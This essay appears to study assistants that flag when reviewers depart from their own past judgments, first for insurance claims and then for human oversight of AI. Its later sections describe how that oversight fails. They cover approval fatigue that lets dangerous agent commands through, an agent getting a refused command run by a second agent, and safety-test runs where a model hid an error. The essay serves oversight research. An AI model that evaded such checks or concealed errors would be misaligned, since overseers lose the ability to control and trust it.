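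Claims reviewers seldom learn whether a decision was correct, so their idea of a suspicious claim is more likely to widen. A departure alert probably would not prevent this, because it shows only how the reviewer decided in the past. In further tests by Lyu and colleagues, giving people examples of the categories did not affect the shift either, though the examples were not their own past judgments.

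The effect may not be universal. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite research that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also trained a small neural network on a similar task, and it made the opposite error by overlooking items from the rare category. An AI reviewer may therefore drift in a different direction from a human one, although a network this simple is weak evidence about modern language models.

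A fixed policy model is well suited to detecting this kind of drift. It predicts the reviewer's decision on each claim from that claim's facts, so its prediction for a given claim doesn't change when fraud becomes rare. If she starts to reject ambiguous claims more often, her approvals fall below the predicted number. An updated model would learn her broader definition of fraud as if she had always used it.

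### Drift under recommendations

When reviewers receive recommendations, their decisions are weaker evidence of their own standards. Suppose the insurance reviewer follows the machine's advice half the time, whatever she thinks, and otherwise decides for herself. If her own standards shift by one standard deviation, her decisions shift by only about half as much, so the average time until the chart raises an alarm rises from about 8 to 27 weeks. If she follows the advice three quarters of the time, it rises to 77 weeks.

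An insurer might welcome this, because accurate advice based on a fixed standard would also limit drift in the reviewer's decisions. But the stability would come from the recommendation system, so if she had stopped noticing weak evidence, nobody would find out until the advice was wrong and the insurer needed her to object. An update to the system could also shift many reviewers' decisions in the same week, which would look like a shared change in their standards.

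Recording the reviewer's decision before she sees the advice helps only partly, because constant advice can also change first decisions, as it did in Noti and Chen's experiment. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which exposure to AI-generated material altered people's standards and beliefs. Departure alerts can have a similar effect if they pull a reviewer back toward her old standards. The drift chart should therefore use her first decisions, and the insurer should still check them with control cases.

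An insurer that wants to keep using recommendations could withhold them for a random tenth of claims and base the chart on those. But with 25 claims a week instead of 250, the same change in her standards would be only about a third as large relative to chance variation. A shift that would take about 8 weeks to detect using all the claims would take between 27 and 77 weeks. Her decisions on the sampled claims could also reflect what she had learned from the recommendations on the other nine tenths.

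## When is a departure from past judgments the right decision?

An alert or a drift chart can show that a reviewer has departed from her past judgments, but not whether she was wrong to. If the past judgments were worse, the departure is an improvement. The main objection to departure-flagging assistants is that they measure consistency, not accuracy.

### A biased record

Suppose the insurance reviewer has rejected 90 percent of tenants' claims for water-damaged furniture, although a fair reviewer would approve 80 percent of them. After a training course, she begins to decide these claims fairly and approves 80 of the next 100. The assistant flags every approval and none of the rejections. If she reverses half of the flagged decisions, 40 tenants lose money that the insurer owes them.

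Leaving tenancy out of the policy model would prevent most of the assistant's alerts. If homeowners file 70 percent of furniture claims, and she used to approve 90 percent of theirs and 10 percent of renters', her overall approval rate before the course was 66 percent. A model that can't distinguish the two groups predicts a 66 percent chance of approval for every claim, which is too close to even odds to trigger an alert whether she approves or denies it. If the model has the claimant's address or type of building, it may still reproduce the old difference.

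A model trained on past choices can preserve a bias that people would reject if they thought about it. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit of Facebook's main feed, which ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, the feed ranked Black friends' posts lower for White users, and White friends' posts lower for Black users. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. These gaps remained after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. But when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts from both groups of friends about equally.

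Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the gap to automatic behavior. People scroll through posts quickly, but they choose friends more deliberately, and the audit did not find the same pattern in the algorithm that suggests new friends. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. A claims record also mixes hurried decisions with careful ones, so a developer could train the policy model only on claims the reviewer studied for several minutes. That would reduce bias caused by haste, but not bias that remains when she decides carefully.

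### Four reasons for the same alert

In the burst-pipe example, the reviewer approves a claim without photographs after rejecting similar ones. Any of four events could lie behind the alert:

| Kind of departure | What happened | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She did not notice that the photographs were missing. | Reject the claim. |
| Fact the policy model cannot see | A plumber's moisture readings confirm the damage. | Keep the approval and add the readings to the record. |
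| Changed standard | She now thinks a plumber's dated invoice is as good as photographs. | Keep the approval, write down the new standard and reopen old claims that it would change. |
| Conflict between principles | The claimant cleaned up at once to prevent mold and took no photographs. The reviewer believes that claimants must prove their losses, but also that nobody should lose money for acting responsibly. | Record the conflict and consult a colleague before settling the claim. |

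Misreading a departure can do harm beyond the claim itself. If the reviewer treats a slip as a new standard, her oversight becomes the rule for later claims. If she treats a new standard as a special fact about one claim, this claimant gets paid while earlier ones with the same kind of invoice do not. If she treats a conflict between principles as a slip, she goes back to rejecting such claims, and the record no longer shows her concern for responsible claimants.

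Moisture readings are an example of the unmodeled knowledge that C measures in the lens model. A changed standard, by contrast, applies to a whole class of claims, so it should produce a run of similar alerts, while slips should be rare and scattered. The 80 alerts about tenants' furniture therefore suggest that her standard has changed, but they don't show whether the new standard is better.

### Why her decisions cannot show which it was

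The log shows the same thing in all four cases, an approval with no photographs. Kleinberg and colleagues call this kind of difficulty an inversion problem. A developer observes behavior and has to infer the state of mind behind it, such as a preference or an expert judgment.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main professional example is a radiologist reading X-rays. Developers usually train an algorithm on what radiologists said about each image, but they want it to reproduce radiologists' considered judgment. Studies suggest that errors may be as much as 25 percent more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no medical-judgment algorithm that accounted for fatigue, and they write that developers typically don't even record how long the radiologist had been working.

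A developer who recorded the insurance reviewer's working hours could ask the model what the reviewer would decide at the start of a shift. This solves only part of the problem, because the developer must already know that tiredness worsens the reviewer's judgment. Collecting more decisions would make the predictions more accurate, but it would not establish whether tiredness has that effect.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the Armstrong who reviewed judgmental bootstrapping.) They split the explanation of a person's behavior into two parts. A reward function, R, gives the value of each action in each situation by her own standards. A planner, p, turns those values into actions and includes all her errors and biases. Her policy, π, is what she actually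 does in every situation:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer would add nothing. Even then, for any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly the observed behavior. Suppose the insurance reviewer always rejects tenants' claims. At least three explanations fit:

- She wants to reject them and does what she wants.
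- She wants to approve them and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She has no preference, and her planner makes her reject them whatever she wants.

People would dismiss the last two explanations as absurd. They could justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they argue that the principle does not help. Once a program describes what she does, each of the three explanations takes only a few extra instructions. A realistic account, with her actual aims and a list of her biases, would be longer. Reversing both her aims and her planner adds almost nothing to its length, so an account with the opposite preferences is about as simple.

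This part of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, which has no settled definition, but the basic point doesn't require one. To separate a person's preferences from her errors, an observer needs assumptions about her aims or rationality that her behavior alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

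The assistant's definition of a slip assumes that the reviewer's careful judgment takes precedence over her quick one. This is usually reasonable when she has missed a document. But Kleinberg and colleagues note that experienced people in predictable conditions can make better decisions automatically than deliberately. A reviewer who has seen thousands of burst-pipe claims may rightly distrust a new one, then talk herself out of her suspicion.

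If a reviewer approves the same claim each time it reappears in her queue, without seeing her earlier answers, the approval was probably not a slip. But the repeated approvals can't show whether she has learned something or picked up a bad habit.

### Principles that apply to many cases at once

A reviewer can also look inconsistent because the software evaluates each decision separately while she does not. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study how developers learn what people want from an automated decision rule. Developers usually describe one case and ask the person to choose between two outcomes, which is also the form of an approve-or-reject decision.

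In Flanigan and Si's model, one person has several priorities, each of which ranks complete decision rules from best to worst. Some priorities, such as "reject claims without proof", are separable, meaning that they determine the right answer in each case regardless of the other cases. Others, such as equal treatment of two groups, are inseparable because the right answer in one case depends on how other cases are decided.

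Suppose the insurance reviewer wants to approve close claims from tenants and homeowners at the same rate. In March, she sees that she has approved 12 of 20 claims from homeowners and 8 of 20 from tenants, so she approves the next tenant's claim. In June, the rates are equal, and she rejects a nearly identical claim from a tenant. A model that uses only the facts of each claim would treat the difference between these decisions as noise, although she followed the same principle both times.

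Flanigan and Si prove that the most strongly inseparable priorities don't show up in case-by-case answers, so a developer can't recover them from those answers even if she knows in advance that the person may hold them. Other inseparable priorities do show up, but a model that assumes every priority is separable can infer the wrong priorities from the answers.

Their theorems concern people who answer questions about a future rule, whereas a claims reviewer knows which decisions she has already made. An insurer could therefore give the policy model her running approval rates as extra cues. That would capture this concern, but only because someone thought to include the rates. The tenant whose claim she rejected in June might also object that an identical claim succeeded in March. In that case, equal treatment of groups conflicts with equal treatment of individuals.

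Flanigan and Si also question whether people can always choose. They distinguish indifference, where no priority gives much reason to prefer either outcome, from conflict, where strong priorities favor opposite outcomes. Their example of conflict is a runaway trolley that will kill either a person's mother or 1,000 strangers. If the software forces an answer, the person may answer arbitrarily, and a developer will mistake that answer for inconsistency or for a preference the person does not have.

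In simulations, Flanigan and Si had artificial respondents resolve such cases in several ways, such as choosing at random or letting one priority decide. When the learning software did not account for this, its accuracy fell a lot on some measures and modestly on others. Letting respondents report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions the software needed. Real people, unlike simulated ones, might report indecision to avoid hard work.

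A claims assistant could also let the reviewer mark a claim as "torn" when she decides it, so that the software doesn't treat her decision as firm evidence of her policy. The mark would also provide information that a predicted probability can't, since a 50 percent chance of approval may mean either that little is at stake for her or that she faces a serious conflict her manager should know about.

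### Criteria that change during the work

People often discover their standards by looking at cases, unlike the reviewer described so far, who knew hers before she opened a file. When that happens, their earliest judgments may be their worst. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports this in nine professionals who build software with language models. They used EvalGen, a tool that asks people to grade a model's outputs as good or bad and then writes automatic checks to match their grades. The model's task was to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe them.

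The nine participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

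Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as "#Nike" and sometimes wrote "Nike", and so rethought what the hashtag rule should forbid. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

One participant twice graded an output as bad only to match earlier grades, not because they believed it was bad. Shankar and colleagues observe that this may be good practice for producing tidy labels, but it makes the grades a worse guide to what the person wants. The participant did this without being shown an alert, and an assistant that flags departures would add to the pressure to match earlier grades.

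The later criteria may not always have been better. Someone who relaxes a rule from "all" to "most" may have realized that it was too strict, or lowered it because the model kept failing. Shankar and colleagues describe participants as adapting their criteria to the model's behavior, which fits both explanations. If the insurance reviewer stops asking for photographs because claimants rarely send them, she may be accepting weaker evidence rather than learning what good evidence is.

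The participants had at most 40 minutes with an unfamiliar task, so the study may overstate how much an experienced reviewer's criteria change. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see, and the outputs keep changing. They compare this to courts, whose standards continue to develop as new cases arrive.

This affects which period of past decisions the assistant should use as its reference. A new reviewer's first few weeks and the weeks after the insurer introduces a new type of policy would both be poor choices. Shankar and colleagues also suggest asking people to regrade earlier outputs after they change a criterion, as teachers do when they revise a marking scheme partway through grading. An old decision then counts as evidence only if the reviewer still stands by it.

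### Treating the alert as a question

If the software can't determine what kind of departure it has found, it can ask the reviewer. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, gives a philosophical argument for this approach. He worries about AI systems that nudge people, changing what they choose by changing how their options appear, without removing any. He argues that widespread use of such systems could leave people with choices that no longer originate with them, a kind of "autocomplete for life". He wants AI to ask questions that help people examine a matter and still form their own judgments.

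The software should ask the reviewer what decided the claim, because "Are you sure?" would still reveal the predicted answer when she can only approve or reject. It also needs a useful response to each possible answer. If she realizes she overlooked the photographs, she changes the decision. If she names the moisture readings, the software adds a field for them so the policy model can use them in future claims. If she says an invoice is now enough, she writes down that standard, and the software finds the old claims the new standard would affect. If she can't decide, the software sends the claim to a colleague.

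Her explanation may be sincere but wrong, as people's explanations were in the choice-blindness experiments. The software can still test her explanation if it applies to other claims. Suppose she rejected 40 old claims for lack of photographs even though they included a plumber's invoice. The software could show her ten of them, mixed with other claims and with her earlier decisions hidden. If she approves nine, she probably holds the new standard. If she approves only two, the invoice was probably not what persuaded her.

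She would need almost seven hours to reopen all 40 claims at ten minutes each, and the insurer might have to pay some of them. The insurer therefore has a reason to prefer that standards never change. But if she applies the new standard only to future claims, some people she rejected under the old one may miss out on payments the new one would have given them.

An amended standard also has to work alongside her other standards. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that derives scoring rules from cases instead of asking people to state their criteria in advance. The paper argues that scoring takes more than a list of criteria. The tool also has to compare cases to find which criteria those with the same score share and which distinguish them from the rest, and its rules must account for every case. The reviewer's rule about invoices might work for burst pipes but also approve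 a theft claim because a plumber visited that week. Running the rule on all her old claims would reveal such results before she adopted it.

None of these checks shows that the new standard is good. A reviewer could sincerely decide that well-written claims are more credible, apply this standard to every old file, and end up consistently unfair to people who write badly. Someone else has to examine the standard, using any evidence the insurer has about which claims proved genuine.

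### Ranking and explaining at the same time

The ranking tool in *Interactive Explainable Ranking* (Zhang and Davis, 2026) leaves inconsistencies for the user to resolve. The user ranks a set of items and explains the ranking with weighted criteria. Earlier tools typically prevented the ranking and the explanation from conflicting, for example by calculating the ranking from the weights. This tool lets the user edit the ranking, criteria and weights separately, and displays any conflicts between them.

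Suppose a teacher ranks three student projects with A first, C second and B last. She scores them out of ten on two criteria, difficulty and presentation, and later adds originality:

| Project | Her rank | Difficulty | Presentation | Originality (added later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

With only the first two criteria, let w be the weight on difficulty and 1 − w the weight on presentation. Project A scores 4 + 5w, C scores 9 − 5w, and B always scores 7. A beats B only if w is above 0.6, and C beats B only if w is below 0.4, so no weights can produce her ranking.

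She may decide that she underrated B and move it up. Or she may realize that B bored her because it copied a standard example, and add originality as a criterion. With weights of 0.35 on difficulty, 0.35 on presentation and 0.30 on originality, A scores 7.25, C 6.95 and B 5.80, which matches her ranking. In a case where different weights on her existing criteria would match her ranking, she could also keep those criteria and change their weights.

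Unlike a departure alert, the tool compares the ranking with criteria the user has stated, not with a model of her past decisions. She can then revise either the ranking or the criteria, whereas an alert usually treats past decisions as settled and prompts her to reconsider only the new one.

Each participant in a small study used both Zhang and Davis's tool and a traditional ranking tool. The results suggest that the new tool helped people produce more consistent rankings that they could explain. Some differences were statistically significant, but Zhang and Davis do not consider them conclusive because there were so few participants. They also did two case studies, one on ranking short films and one on grading open-ended student projects. In the grading study, privacy regulations required them to turn off the tool's AI features. They propose a semester-long trial and tests that remove individual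 features to see which ones help.

Consistency is a weak test of such a tool, because the user can always remove a conflict by adding a criterion. If the teacher just dislikes the student who made B, she can invent a criterion called "flair", give B a two for it, and have a consistent explanation. A new criterion is more credible if she defines it before scoring the projects and another teacher gives them similar scores on it.

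The tool can also suggest where a new item belongs in the ranking, using an uncertain estimate from AI or another source, and the user checks each placement. This saves time when there are many items, but the suggestion, like any recommendation shown first, could anchor her ranking.

### Decisions that people would endorse

A defender of these assistants can accept all of this and still argue that people often act in ways they would not endorse. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note its publisher calls rough, describes hypothetical "guardian angels" that flag when a person may be about to do something she would seriously regret and help her think about what she wants. Forethought contrasts them with similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. It generally favors helping people make better decisions by their own standards, but concedes that a decision someone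 endorses can still be bad for the world.

This defense works best for slips, because the reviewer would agree that she made a mistake. It does not justify holding her to every past decision, since she may not endorse those either. Forethought's sketch of a better recommender system suggests a remedy. The system would ask people some days later whether the content they viewed was worthwhile, and learn from those answers as well as from what attracts them.

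A claims assistant could do the same by asking the reviewer to reconsider a random 5 percent of her decisions a week later. At 50 claims a day, the developer would get about 50 reconsidered decisions a month, which would be enough to train a small policy model after two or three months. The developer would still be assuming that the reviewer's later judgment is better, but the assumption would be explicit, and an insurer could reject it. If the reviewer is biased against tenants even on reflection, she will endorse her biased decisions when she reconsiders them.

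### Becoming more like oneself

Even an accurate model of what a person usually endorses could narrow her choices. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested this with AI agents that choose on people's behalf. For each of 1,000 Facebook users, they had a language model choose between pairs of pages the user already followed. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalized agent had the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a summary of the user's posts. For comparison, they also picked a page from each pair at random.

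The table shows how far the agents' selections differed from the random ones, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from popular taste | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Variety in the personalities of the pages' followers | +0.12 | −0.09 |

Personalization kept people's choices more distinct from everyone else's but reduced the variety within each person's choices, probably because the agent picks the most likely option every time. If someone chooses comedies 70 percent of the time and dramas 30 percent, an agent that always picks the more likely genre will never choose a drama.

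In a second study, 348 people chose movies, books or podcasts from catalogs of 150 items, and agents made the same number of choices for them. The personalized agents again chose a narrower range than the generic ones. But when a personalized model only sorted the catalog and people chose for themselves, the variety of their choices did not change significantly.

A departure alert is closer to the sorted catalog, because the reviewer still decides. That is mildly reassuring, but unlike sorting, an alert challenges the reviewer's choice, interrupting her just as she does something unusual. Variety is also less valuable in claims decisions than in movies. An insurer wants similar claims to get similar decisions, so it loses something only when alerts discourage justified exceptions.

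Suppose the reviewer approves 60 claims of a kind she nearly always rejects, and 40 of these approvals are slips while 20 are justified exceptions. If the assistant flags all 60 and she reverses half at random, she corrects about 20 slips but also reverses about ten justified approvals. Her accuracy improves and her record looks more uniform, but about ten people with good claims go unpaid because their circumstances were unusual. Asking her why she approved each claim would probably save some of those exceptions, since a justified one usually rests on a fact in the file.

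## What could such an assistant add to human oversight of AI systems, and how could it fail?

People who oversee AI systems compare a model's answers, approve the actions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or placing orders) and grade safety tests. They often make the same kind of judgment hundreds of times, so an assistant that flags departures from their past judgments would have a record to learn from. It would work much as it does for the insurance reviewer, except that the overseer is checking an AI system that may learn from her decisions.

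| Task | Past judgment | How many accumulate | Possible alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers for training | Which of two answers she preferred | About 2,000 a month, at 100 a day | "You preferred an answer that guesses a dosage. You rejected guesses like this in three earlier pairs." |
| Approving an agent's actions | Whether she allowed a command, a purchase or the use of her data | Up to hundreds in one session | "You allowed a deletion with no backup. You blocked two others in May." |
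| Grading safety evaluations | The grade she gave a recorded test | Dozens or hundreds per evaluation | "You passed a run in which the model hid an error. You failed two similar runs." |

### Comparing answers for training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads two answers to a prompt and picks the better one, or gives each a score. The developer then trains the model to produce answers that annotators prefer.

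Annotators' scores are often inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each annotator gave to similar prompts and answers, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. The typical annotator was inconsistent on more than half of the pairs in the PRISM dataset and about a third in the PluriHarms dataset. Some of these differences may be justified, because two similar answers can differ in the one sentence that matters. An assistant that used the same criterion would interrupt annotators constantly, so it would need a much stricter threshold.

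Showing an annotator the same item twice gives cleaner evidence. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyzes a scheme in which a company does this and bases pay on how often the two answers match. Over a wide range of sample sizes, the scheme measured annotators' quality better than comparing their answers with an expert's, especially when preferences were almost evenly split. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer would match her earlier answer every time and earn full pay.

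Alerts could make an annotator's comparisons more informative by reducing her random slips. If she makes such slips in a share s of nearly even choices, each of her comparisons is worth about (1 − 2s)² as much as one made without them. Reducing her slips from 15 to 10 percent would raise that value from 0.49 to 0.64, as if the developer had collected about 30 percent more comparisons. The developer could instead buy more comparisons, since random slips average out over many annotators. Neither approach would remove a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for confident answers.

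### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents ask for permission so often that people stop reading the requests, a problem Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent run everything without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains.

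Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure does not prove carelessness. But the website Hyrax reports that in a test with dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent. The share they blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

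This makes a record of approvals a poor reference for the assistant. If those decisions all belonged to one overseer, the policy model would learn that she usually approves dangerous commands. It would stay silent when she approved one, and it might flag her 143 correct refusals. Training the model only on decisions from the start of each session would not solve the problem, because even then the testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Drawing on interviews with software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

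Judgments of whole plans may be a better source than responses to individual prompts. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than prompts. Developers could also ask an overseer to judge a few hundred invented requests when she is rested, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg proposed for transplant surgeons.

Plans also show how actions combine. An agent might read a customer list, compress a file and send an email, and the overseer may have approved each of these many times. An assistant that compares approvals one at a time would find nothing unusual, because only the sequence shows that the customer list is leaving the company. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge whether to approve an action may lie outside the action.

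### Tools that approve in the user's place

Most new tools for this problem reduce the number of decisions people make instead of checking those decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* makes permission decisions on the user's behalf, and in August 2026 the company made it the default on several plans. In the test with dangerous commands, its classifier blocked 937 of 1,053, or 89 percent, and did not get worse as sessions went on. That figure means little without the rate at which the classifier blocks safe commands, since a filter that blocked every command would score 100 percent. Still, a tired person would struggle to match 89 percent, even if an alert sent her back to a prompt she had barely read.

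Unlike auto mode, the assistant in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) learns how each user decides. The researchers asked people which personal data an agent could use for various tasks, then had a language model predict each person's answers from that person's earlier answers and from those of people with similar habits.

| What the model used or predicted | Accuracy |
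|---|---|
| No past decisions by this user | 66.9% |
| Her decisions on 1 to 4 earlier queries | 77.7% |
| Her decisions on 4 to 16 earlier queries | 85.1% |
| The same, counting only the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident | 94.4% |

Always predicting "allow" would have been right 69 percent of the time, and the model beat that baseline only after it was given some of the user's own decisions. The test was also easier than real use because it included only answers that people had marked "always" or "never", which left out many close calls. For one user who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, accuracy was 49 percent.

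The same model could flag departures if the user made each decision before seeing its prediction. On the requests where it was most confident, about 6 decisions in 100 would differ from its prediction and trigger an alert. If she made a mistake on 2 in 100 of these requests, at most about a third of the alerts would catch a mistake.

Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, present a model that predicts which actions a user would authorize. They envision showing her those actions as a batch to approve together. The model accounts for permissions that depend on others. For example, an agent can't place an order without permission to add items to the cart and use the credit card. If the chance that she allows the cart is 0.9, the chance that she allows the card is 0.6, and the chance that she allows the order given both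 is 0.8, the model multiplies them to predict a 0.43 chance that she authorizes the order. The user still decides, but she sees the batch first, and this recommendation could anchor her judgment. An alert could also use the dependencies. If she allows an order after refusing access to her card, the two decisions conflict, and software can detect this without a policy model.

Another alternative is to have users write rules in advance, but in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users who did this blocked fewer overreaching actions than users who were asked to approve actions as they came up. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, 15 ran automatically, and users approved the other 133 when the agent asked, as their rules required. A rule that requires the agent to ask does not record what the user would answer,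 so it gives the assistant nothing to compare her approval with.

None of these tools checks an overseer's new decision against her earlier ones. One that did would compete with permission prompts for her attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks for approval five times with one that asks 300 times. By the last of the 300 requests, the reviewer is clicking by reflex, so the guard that asks more often can be less safe. Alerts should therefore replace some routine prompts instead of adding to them. The software also has to delay a flagged action until the overseer responds, because a second look is useless if the agent has already, for example, deleted a file.

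### Grading safety evaluations

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it helps with dangerous requests, hides its mistakes or disobeys instructions. Graders read transcripts of these tests and mark each one. They make fewer judgments than someone who has to approve or reject hundreds of an agent's commands, so they have time to spend ten minutes on an alert. Each judgment can also affect whether the developer releases the model.

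In AI oversight, detecting drift in a reviewer's standards may be more valuable than catching single slips, because developers compare a new model's grades with its predecessor's. In the study of AI job interviewers, a change in who did the scoring hid an improvement, and more lenient graders could likewise hide a decline in safety. Developers can check for drift by mixing unmarked transcripts from the old model into the new batch as control cases.

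A reviewer's record of past judgments goes out of date quickly. Developers replace tests that have become too easy, and newer models fail in new ways. A policy model trained on last year's transcripts would have few cases like this year's to draw on, and a new scoring guide would invalidate many of the old grades.

### When the reviewer is an AI model

Developers increasingly use language models to grade answers and approve actions. An assistant could show a model reviewer the model's own past cases, just as it would show human reviewers theirs. Experiments from November 2026 suggest that this can change the model's decisions in unwanted ways, even if the alert leaves out the outcomes of those cases.

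Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave language models refund, warranty and claim requests, along with policies paraphrased from those of companies such as Airbnb and Apple. They chose 65 close calls, which one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sometimes approved and sometimes denied. With each request, they showed three past cases that differed from it in only a few facts. They varied the recorded decisions and the facts separately.

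One guest requested a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six attempts. The researchers then added three past cases that deserved denial, such as one in which the guests had left the tap running. DeepSeek denied the request all six times when these cases were recorded as denied, and approved it all six times when they were falsely recorded as approved.

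Without the recorded decisions, the facts of the cases had the opposite effect. DeepSeek approved the request every time when it appeared next to three weak cases. When the three cases were strong, such as an apartment with no running water, DeepSeek denied the request every time and called the problem in it a minor inconvenience.

The table shows the average change in approval rates over all 65 requests, in percentage points:

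| Model | Recorded decisions changed from "deny" to "approve" | Facts changed from weak to strong cases, no decisions shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not significant) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not significant) | −27.2 |

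The largest Claude and GPT models did not follow the recorded decisions, but the facts of the recorded cases influenced all seven models. The models may have identified what the new request lacked compared with the strong cases, or the strong cases may simply have raised their standard for approval. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

Warnings only partly reduced the effect of the recorded decisions on DeepSeek. Telling it that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect from 39 to 22 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions at all reduced the effect only to 29 points. When the past cases were variants of a different request, the effect was about 6 points and not statistically significant.

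In another test, a keyword search picked the past cases from a store, as it might in a real system. When Yao and colleagues reversed every decision in the store, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 25 points toward the false decisions, while Opus and Sol showed no clear change. On requests that three people had also judged, adding correctly decided cases lowered agreement with the human answer by 20 points for Opus and by 15 for Sol, which had agreed 95 percent of the time with no past cases.

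An assistant would show past cases after the reviewer's first decision rather than before it, and usually only when the case seemed clear. Both differences might weaken these effects. Limiting the assistant to clear cases may not help much, though, because the recorded decisions had just as much influence on requests where many more attempts showed that DeepSeek leaned strongly one way.

With AI reviewers, developers can take the simpler option of rerunning the case in a new conversation, with no record and no alert. If the model denied a claim once and approves it in the next five runs, the denial was probably a slip. Unlike a person, the model won't remember the claim in a new conversation. The software can still use past cases to decide what to rerun, as long as the reviewer doesn't see them. Like alerts, reruns remove only random errors.

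### New behavior and work the overseer cannot judge

A record of past judgments contains nothing about behavior that has never occurred before. Suppose an overseer refuses to let an agent run a command, and the agent asks a second agent to run it. The policy model may predict with high confidence that she will approve the second request, simply because it comes from a trusted program. If she refuses, she gets an alert even though she has noticed something new. The software should therefore measure how similar the nearest past cases are and display "no precedent" when none is close, so that a lack of guidance from her past judgments isn't presented as inconsistency.

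Consistency also doesn't help when the overseer can't judge the work. Suppose an overseer approves long code changes because they are neatly formatted, and formatting is unrelated to safety. Her rule is then uncorrelated with one that works (G in the lens model equation is zero), so her approvals remain uncorrelated with safety even after her slips are removed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight is a real solution only if people can see for themselves what the system is doing. An assistant trained on their past approvals does not give them that ability.

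Experts can judge some work even though a model may not be able to predict their judgments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only 92 pairs of proposals, for which a researcher was highly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers would agree with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time.

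Nearly all the models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though those two were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of models means little.

In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with 50 slips, a policy model that is right 60 percent of the time would catch 30 slips and raise 380 false alerts. Only 7 percent of its alerts would be right, compared with 5 percent for flagging decisions at random.

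*TASTE* may underestimate what a policy model could do, because it tested general models against a group's preferences, while a policy model would learn from one expert's record. Baig and colleagues also found that Fable 5 reached 69 percent on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. Before the discussions, the researchers themselves agreed with one another only about 53 percent of the time, sometimes because one of them had misread a proposal. An alert could catch such a misreading if the model could predict the expert's considered view.

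### An assistant that cannot be trusted

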